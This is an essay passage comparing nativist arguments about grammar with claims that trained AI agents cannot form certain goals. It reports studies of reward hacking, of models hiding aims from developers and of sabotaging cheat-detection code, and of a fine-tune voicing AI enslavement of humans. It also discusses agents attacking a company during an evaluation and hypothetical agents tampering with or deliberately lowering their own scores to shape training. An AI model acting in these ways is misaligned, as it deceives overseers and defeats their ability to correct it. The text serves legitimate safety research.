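Training can also change how models tend to behave, in ways that nobody rewarded.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained the model with reward on real programming tasks where such cheats worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat.

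At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims from its developers. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

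MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the model's training instructions by one line, so that they presented cheating as acceptable. Cheating was still rewarded, and the model did it on more than 99% of occasions, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Their explanation is that, in the text the model learned from, cheating goes together with other kinds of bad conduct, so rewarding the model for cheating against its instructions strengthens a wider pattern. If the instructions permit the cheat, the model is simply following them. Similarly, five ticks on the linguist's list meant something different to the learner once she knew how somebody had chosen the forms. The update rule leads to the same expectation, because the instructions are part of the situation *s* in π(a|s). Changing them changes which weights made the cheat likely, and hence which weights the reward strengthens.

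Training on examples alone can also cause this kind of spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. Here too the effect depended on context, and the same kind of code did not produce the wider misbehaviour when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security.

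The spread is also uneven, and it depends partly on the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models as they read test questions, before any fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers could partly predict from these recordings how badly the models would answer each question after the fine-tuning.

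### Do examples teach skills and reward teach goals?

Learning from examples can affect a model's goals as well as its skills, so developers can't look for bad goals in the rewards alone. Betley's model received no reward during fine-tuning, yet a few thousand examples changed how it treated people who asked it about other things. MacDiarmid's model did receive rewards, but its wider misbehaviour depended on instructions that nobody scored and on associations it had presumably learned from text. Reward can also change skills, as it did in the networks that went beyond 10 operations.

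Arguably, neither model acquired a goal in the strict sense, since both behaved acceptably most of the time on some of the tests. "Disposition" is the safer word for a tendency to misbehave in one answer out of five. But a disposition to sabotage work on detecting cheating is close enough to a goal to worry a developer, and neither kind of training produced it alone.

The difference that holds up is that a model must try something before it can learn from reward, which isn't necessary when it learns from examples. With either kind of training, the other changes in the model depend on what it already associates with the behaviour it is learning.

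Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell which training stage a model's disposition came from. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents seemed to be mainly interested in the evaluation's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents could have learned to care about scorers from reward, or from the large amount of text they were trained on about tests and how people cheat on them.

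## Does the argument for innate exclusion carry over to goals?

When an agent attacks a company or sabotages its developers' work, investigators can study that behaviour even if they can't tell which stage of training produced it. If a goal never appears, they have only its absence to explain, and they might explain it the way Chomsky explains the errors children never make. The table puts the two arguments in the same form, with G standing for some goal.

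| Step | Grammar | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Children never adopt the first-auxiliary rule. | Agents trained in a certain way never form goal G. |
| 2 | Nobody corrected them for using it. | Their training never penalised G. |
| 3 | The best explanation is that innate structure excludes the rule. | The best explanation is that built-in structure excludes G. |
| Conclusion | Children cannot adopt the rule, whatever they hear. | Such agents cannot form G, whatever their training. |

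The fuller argument about grammar used separate premises to rule out general-purpose learning and learning from other sentences. Here step 3 covers both kinds of learning, because they are the main alternatives to an innate exclusion.

The arguments about language and goals start from different kinds of fact. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) bases the linguistic argument mainly on the observation that learners reliably arrive at the correct generalisation although their input fits many others. Children avoid the first-auxiliary rule because they all end up with a different one. Reward-trained agents do not reliably arrive at the goal their trainers intended, as the agents that ran past the coin showed, so the only evidence for the argument about goals is that agents do not acquire certain goals.

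An agent may never form a particular goal even if nothing excludes it. If 1,000 goals fit the agent's training equally well and each training run ends with one of them, ten runs will leave at least 990 goals unformed.

### How many learners has anyone checked?

Dupre points out that nativists can make their argument about each child separately. If one child masters a rule without hearing sentences that could teach it, something else must explain how she did it. But a single exception refutes the claim that learners *never* do something, so support for that claim depends on how many learners researchers have checked and how much those learners differ.

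The evidence for grammar is broad. Of the world's thousands of languages, none is known to form questions by the first-auxiliary rule. Children also learn language in very different circumstances. Dupre cites the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, whose children show no sign of delay even though adults believe infants understand nothing and so do not treat them as conversation partners. However, researchers have tested few children on long questions, and some of those children occasionally made the first-auxiliary error.

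The evidence about goals comes from a small number of models. A few companies build the leading ones, using similar networks and overlapping collections of text, and several may be further-trained versions of the same pretrained model. Ten such versions provide less independent evidence than ten children would.

Small agents take so little compute that researchers can train them in large numbers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which re-examined the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that the original game shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They drew new objects without this flaw, put them in a smaller maze, and trained 100 agents to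 reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained in.

Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem. A network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents which had learned to find the yellow line in the green grid went for the green line, while those that used the red grid went for the gem. When they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. The apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of grid, which could change with the random seed.

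Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one on 11 different choices between objects. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated competently. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, someone who trains five agents has a 99% chance of missing it, and would need about 1,530 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They note that such an experiment would be infeasible with the leading AI models. So when people say that no model has ever formed this goal, they usually have evidence only that a few models did not show it in a few tests.

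### What "never penalised" leaves open

If an agent never acts on a goal, its trainers have no behaviour to penalise. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a version of this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He imagines an agent with one learning process that updates its beliefs and another that adjusts its desires to fit the rewards it gets. The second process can't respond to a reward the agent has never received. Sometimes an agent avoids a reward on purpose, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". His example is that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted.

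A man avoids cigarettes because he thinks he could too easily develop a craving for them, so his history contains no smoking and no punishment for smoking. It would be wrong to infer from this history that he can't develop a craving.

Training can also make a behaviour rarer without penalising it. If reward raises the logit of action A by 3 and leaves the logit of an untried action C unchanged, the odds of C relative to A fall by a factor of e³, or about 20. Penalising a similar behaviour can also make the untried one rarer. An agent that loses reward for lying about its results may become less likely to falsify them in other ways, although no trainer ever saw it do so.

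The agent can't tell from its own record whether C is a good idea. In the earlier calculation, a child could learn from the forms she never heard because speakers drew their examples from the language she was trying to learn. An agent's scored actions come from its own policy. If it has never done C in 1,000 attempts, that record was equally probable whether C would have earned a high reward or a heavy penalty, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the linguist who wrote her own list.

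An outside observer can learn something about the agent from the record, but not much about exclusion. If the agent is unable to do C, the probability of seeing no C in 1,000 attempts is 1. If it does C once in 10,000 attempts on average, as in the earlier three-action example, the probability is still about 0.90. The record is therefore evidence for exclusion by a factor of only 1.1. To reach the factor of 1,024 that the child got from five sentences, the observer would need about 69,000 attempts without C, or about 6.9 million if the agent does C once in a million attempts.

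Language models are a mixed case. Their pretraining text comes from people, just as the sentences a child hears come from speakers, so a goal's absence from that text would be informative, as never hearing "enjoy to sing" is for a child. But people have written at length about most of the goals that worry developers, including in stories about machines that pursue them.

### Other ways for a goal to be missing

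Suppose a goal is absent from every agent of some kind, and training did nothing to discourage it. An innate exclusion would explain this, but so would several other things. The agents may never have tried any action whose reward would have strengthened the goal. They may have acquired another goal that earned just as much reward and was more likely from the start. If they are language models, their pretraining may have made the goal improbable.

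A goal can also be missing because an earlier goal made it unnecessary. Brown and Young's agents learned to value a new feature less because they already valued another feature of the same object. Reversing the order of training on two objects that shared a feature could significantly change what an agent ended up valuing. The network was of the same type both times, so nothing built into it can account for that difference.

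Linguists who favour innate explanations can answer the corresponding objection about children by pointing to deaf children who invented structured signs with almost no language to learn from. Researchers could do something similar with agents by training them from random weights, which would rule out pretraining as an explanation but not lack of exploration or equal reward.

In other respects, an exclusion should be easier to establish in a network than in a child. Dupre describes how a nativist theory makes the child's task easier but leaves more to be explained by evolution, since the innate structure has to come from somewhere. A network's initial structure comes from engineers, who know how many layers it has, how the layers connect and how the program picks the starting weights. This doesn't prove that a network has no exclusions, because a design can have consequences its engineers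 didn't foresee. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who claims that a network has one which part of the design produces it.

### Languages fit their learners

A deeper difference between the two arguments is what the learner is trying to learn. In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) argue that children guess right about grammar because languages have changed to suit them. Over thousands of generations, people have passed on forms that are easy to learn and use, while awkward ones have died out.

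They compare the usual picture of language learning to an unreasonable quiz show in which contestants must find the correct answer from inadequate information. In their view, the child only has to give the same answer as everybody else. This is much easier if everybody else shares her biases, because her first guess is likely to be the one earlier children made.

*Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution* (Chater and Christiansen, 2010) distinguishes learning to match other people from learning about the natural world. A child who learns to catch a ball has to get the physics right, whatever anyone else believes about balls. When she learns to nod, she only needs to do what the people around her do, because a nod means yes in northern Europe and no in Greece, and neither is more correct.

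The goals that trainers intend did not develop this way. Nobody passed "find the coin" or "do what the user wants" through generations of neural networks and kept the versions that networks found easy to learn. A trainer's intentions are external facts to an AI, as the path of a ball is to a child. An AI does have to match people, but this is easy only if its first guesses are the same as theirs. A network that naturally uses the green grid to recognise a yellow line does not share its trainers' first guesses. So a strong bias can help a child acquire grammar and still lead an agent to the wrong goal.

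It is also risky to infer that a rule is innately excluded from the fact that no language has it, because a slight bias in how languages change can make a learnable rule very rare. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the communities using a disfavoured rule switch to a favoured one, while 0.01% switch the other way. In the long run, only about 1% of languages will have the disfavoured rule (0.01 divided by 1.01), even though 99% of the communities that have it pass it on to the next generation.

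Agents trained separately do not pass their goals on to each other, so nothing comparable magnifies their biases. If researchers established that thousands of independently trained agents all lacked a certain goal, this would be more direct evidence about the learners than a gap in the world's languages is. The evidence becomes less direct when developers train new models on text written by older ones, or keep the training methods that happened to work, because either practice lets the biases of earlier models affect later ones.

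Christiansen and Chater also argue that an innate grammar of the traditional kind could not have evolved. Once human groups had spread out, each would have evolved to suit its own language, but a baby from anywhere can learn any language. Languages also change much faster than genes, so any arbitrary rule would have changed before natural selection could build it into the genes. They allow for adaptations that help with any language, such as a better memory or the ability to work out what someone means.

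Their critics think this leaves too much unexplained. In *A biological infrastructure for communication underlies the cultural evolution of languages*, De Ruiter and Levinson (2008) agree that the traditional innate grammar is implausible, but ask why other primates have no complex languages if languages simply adapt to large primate brains. They think humans evolved a specialised ability to communicate with arbitrary signals. Dupre objects that sign languages such as Nicaragua's are too young for generations of learners to have shaped them.

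In some computer simulations, each generation learns a language from the previous one's output. The languages come to express complex meanings by combining reusable parts, although the learners differ a great deal from one simulation to another. A sceptic can further object that this only reveals biases the programmers had put into the learners. Simon Kirby replies in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that the result also depends on the transmission bottleneck, which limits how much of the language each generation gets to learn from.

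These objections matter for how much of language is innate, but they don't remove the contrast with goals. The deaf children in Nicaragua created a language that suited them, even if they had little time to refine it, whereas trainers choose the goals that a reward-trained agent is meant to learn.

### Exclusions that networks do have

There is still a reasonable case for carrying part of the argument over. No learner, whether a child or a network trained with reward, can generalise from limited data without some bias. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) says that testing whether general learning is enough for grammar requires a learner that has no built-in bias specific to language but still develops the preferences in question. One can look for the equivalent with goals in networks that have no part designed for any particular goal.

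Brown and Young's agents had preferences of this kind. Of all the features, a cross most influenced which other objects they pursued, and the colour black influenced them least. Training on one feature sometimes increased or decreased how much agents valued a different one. The agents had no text to learn from, so these tendencies must come from the network, the training method and the mazes.

Findings about agents' mistaken goals could support a style of nativist argument that Dupre describes. Some linguists hold that when children make a grammatical mistake, they have adopted a rule that some other human language allows. If so, the mistakes are evidence of which rules children can consider. If researchers found that agents' mistaken goals also stayed within a narrow and predictable range, the absence of goals outside that range would look less like an accident. Brown and Young made a start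 by successfully predicting choices between unfamiliar objects, but only for coloured shapes in a maze.

A few goals are also impossible for some networks to learn. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a black background, a black line was invisible in all three grids. No seed and no reward could have led an agent to seek out black lines, because it had no way to tell where they were. Similarly, an agent that sees only the current picture and has no memory cannot aim to visit two places in turn, unless something in the picture shows where it went last. In both cases, an identifiable part of the design excludes the goal, and an engineer can remove the exclusion by changing the background or adding a memory.

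Some goals may be too complicated to form in practice. On the shortest-description view of learning, each extra bit needed to state a goal halves its starting odds. A goal that takes 30 bits more than a rival starts out about a billion times less likely, and if both earn the same reward, training doesn't change those odds. Ngo's view that reward is a hard goal to learn because it is abstract could be a milder example. This bias makes complicated goals unlikely without excluding them, but trainers might never see the difference.

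Developers would be unwise to rely on innate exclusion to rule out goals. How simple a goal is depends on what the learner has already learned, and a model trained on thousands of pages about test scores can represent "get a high score" very simply. A finding about children in 1987 still applies today because human brains have changed little since linguists began studying them. But developers replace their networks every few months, often with larger ones, and a goal that was too complicated for one model may not be for its successor.

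### Can a genome specify values?

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about people. Turner, who doubts that reward becomes an agent's goal, also doubts that our genes can directly specify what we value. People form the concept of death after birth, from experience, and it involves different brain cells in different people. Turner concludes that genes cannot build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and then makes them afraid. Genes could build a circuit that responds to the senses, such as one that recognises cute faces and triggers a reward, because the wiring from the eye is predictable.

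Part of his argument is that people who are blind from birth care about other people as much as anyone does, even though their brains organise many functions differently. A circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss that concept in their brains.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this makes the mind too much of a blank slate. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering over 14 million pairs of twins, in which genetic differences accounted on average for 49% of the variation in human traits. For political values the figure is about 40%. For some traits the influence of genes grows with age, which would be surprising if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth. Miller also thought Turner's reasoning would wrongly rule out genes building hearts and spines. Genes do this without needing to locate anything in a finished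 body, and he saw no reason why values should be different.

Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope answered that they had never denied that values are heritable, and that he would have guessed around 50% himself. Their claim was about how genes influence values. This seems to me the weak point in Miller's critique, because the same heritability could arise from genes that specify political opinions or from genes that affect how much a person enjoys conflict. Twin studies also explain only differences between people, so they could not detect the innate grammar that Chomsky thinks everyone shares.

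Byrnes takes a position between the two. He thinks people have an innate *reward function*, a set of rules in the brain that makes some things feel good and others bad, and that they learn their desires from it. He guesses that describing the reward function would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. An innate reward function can also explain why genes matter more as people age. A child whose reward function inclines her towards authoritarian politics may not hear an authoritarian argument until she is an adult, and then find it appealing.

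Byrnes also suggests how genes might get round Turner's problem. The brain could start with crude built-in detectors for faces and voices, and use them to train a second detector to recognise thoughts about other people. The second detector would learn only when someone is present, but it would keep working when nobody is. Byrnes imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for vaporising a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering would itself feel bad, even though he has never met an alien and nobody would find out. In this way, genes could attach a reward to an abstract idea without fixing in advance where in the brain the idea will form. Byrnes presents this as a sketch of how social instincts work, not as an established mechanism.

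Whether an innate grammar would count against Turner's claim depends on what it contains. According to Dupre, one older theory gives the child a built-in choice between languages that put the verb before its object and languages that put it after. To use this, she has to recognise verbs and objects in the language she hears, and nobody is born knowing which English words are verbs. If genes can attach a rule to categories whose members each child has to learn, they can do something very like what Turner thinks they can't. An innate grammar that consists only of Merge would not count against his claim, because Merge affects how the child combines expressions of any kind, so the genes do not have to locate a learned concept.

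The smaller theory also explains less. Christiansen and Chater point out in *The language faculty that wasn't* that an ability to build phrases inside phrases does not explain how a child knows the specific patterns that made people suspect an innate grammar in the first place, such as that "him" in "John sees him" cannot mean John. So the kind of innate grammar that would be strong evidence against Turner is one that many linguists have moved away from.

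### An agent that never alters its own score

Suppose developers pretrain a language model and then train it with reward to write programs. A file on the same computer records the model's score after each task. The model could overwrite this file, and nobody has told it not to, but it has not done so in 100,000 training tasks. Training has therefore never penalized it for altering its score. Does something built into the model prevent it from developing the goal of doing so?

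Turner's argument about genes gives a reason to doubt that the argument for innate exclusion carries over to goals. He thinks genes cannot detect, among other things, a person's thought of tampering with their own rewards. Similarly, none of a network's random weights represents a score before training, so its designers could hardly have built in an aversion to altering one.

The *action* also can't be strictly excluded here, because overwriting a file takes a sequence of tokens and the model gives every token a probability above zero. In the experiment Turner cites, tampering occurred in about one trial in 4,000. At that rate, someone who ran 1,000 trials would have a 78% chance of seeing none. The *goal* might still be excluded. The sign of that goal would be an agent that kept raising its score by whatever means its circumstances allowed.

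The table compares this exclusion with three other explanations across three tests. In the first, developers train the agent to imitate one example of overwriting the file, then return to ordinary training with reward. In the second, they change the pretraining text. In the third, they repeat the original training with new random seeds.

| Explanation | One demonstration, then reward | Different pretraining text | New random seeds |
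|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is excluded | The agent may copy the commands but does not find other ways to raise its score | The goal still does not form | The goal is absent from every run |
| The agent never tried it | Overwriting becomes common | Overwriting appears if the text explains how to do it | Absent from most runs, common in a few |
| It earns nothing extra | Overwriting appears but does not spread | Overwriting may appear but does not spread | Rare, at rates that vary by chance |
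| The text taught an aversion | One demonstration changes little, but several may be enough | Overwriting appears if the text treats it as acceptable | Absent from nearly all runs |

An example with invented numbers shows why the demonstration separates these cases. Suppose the agent would overwrite the file once in a million tasks, and the demonstration makes this 1,000 times as likely. The agent will then overwrite the file about 100 times in the next 100,000 tasks. If overwriting scores 1 and the agent's honest programs average 0.5, each overwrite gets a credit of 0.5 and the behaviour becomes more common. If the honest programs already average 0.99, the credit is only 0.01 and reward hardly strengthens the behaviour. Harder tasks would lower the agent's average score and increase the credit for overwriting.

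An aversion learned from text could put the starting odds much lower, perhaps at one in a trillion. One demonstration would raise them to one in a billion, still too low for the developers to see any effect, but four equally effective demonstrations would bring them to about even. One failed demonstration is therefore weak evidence of an exclusion. A success would not rule one out either, because the agent may have learned only a sequence of commands. The developers could check by moving the score to a database that needs different commands and seeing whether the agent still goes after it.

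Changing the text requires similar care, since a document about overwriting scores can both teach a model how to do it and suggest that it is acceptable. Developers could pretrain one copy on documents that explain the commands but condemn their use, and another on documents that approve of altering scores but don't explain how. If only the second copy starts to overwrite the file, an aversion is the better explanation. MacDiarmid's experiment, in which the model first read about ways to cheat, did not separate knowledge from approval.

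Training with new seeds is most useful for detecting a behaviour that agents would exploit if they came across it. If an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of trying the behaviour on each task, about 10% of runs of 100,000 tasks would include at least one attempt. If the first attempt came early enough, reward could make the behaviour common by the end of the run. The developers would need about 30 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If they saw none, they could rule out little more than a behaviour of about that frequency, since a strong aversion and an exclusion would both produce 30 runs without an attempt. They would also have to decide whether to repeat the pretraining with a new seed or only the reward stage, because 30 reward runs from a single pretrained model share whatever that model picked up by chance.

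None of the three tests deals well with an agent that holds back on purpose, as Byrnes does with cigarettes. Such an agent might understand that overwriting the file would earn a high reward, and that the reward would change what it wants. Developers could check for this motive by truthfully telling the agent that nothing it does in a particular session will be used to train it. If it believed them, an agent that was only protecting its present desires would lose that reason to leave the file alone, while one that cared about writing good programs would still have no reason to touch it.

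Such an agent might also lower its own score. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes mentions that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to keep their present aims. An agent could likewise give itself a low score for behaviour it did not want training to strengthen, and developers who checked only for scores that were too high would miss it.
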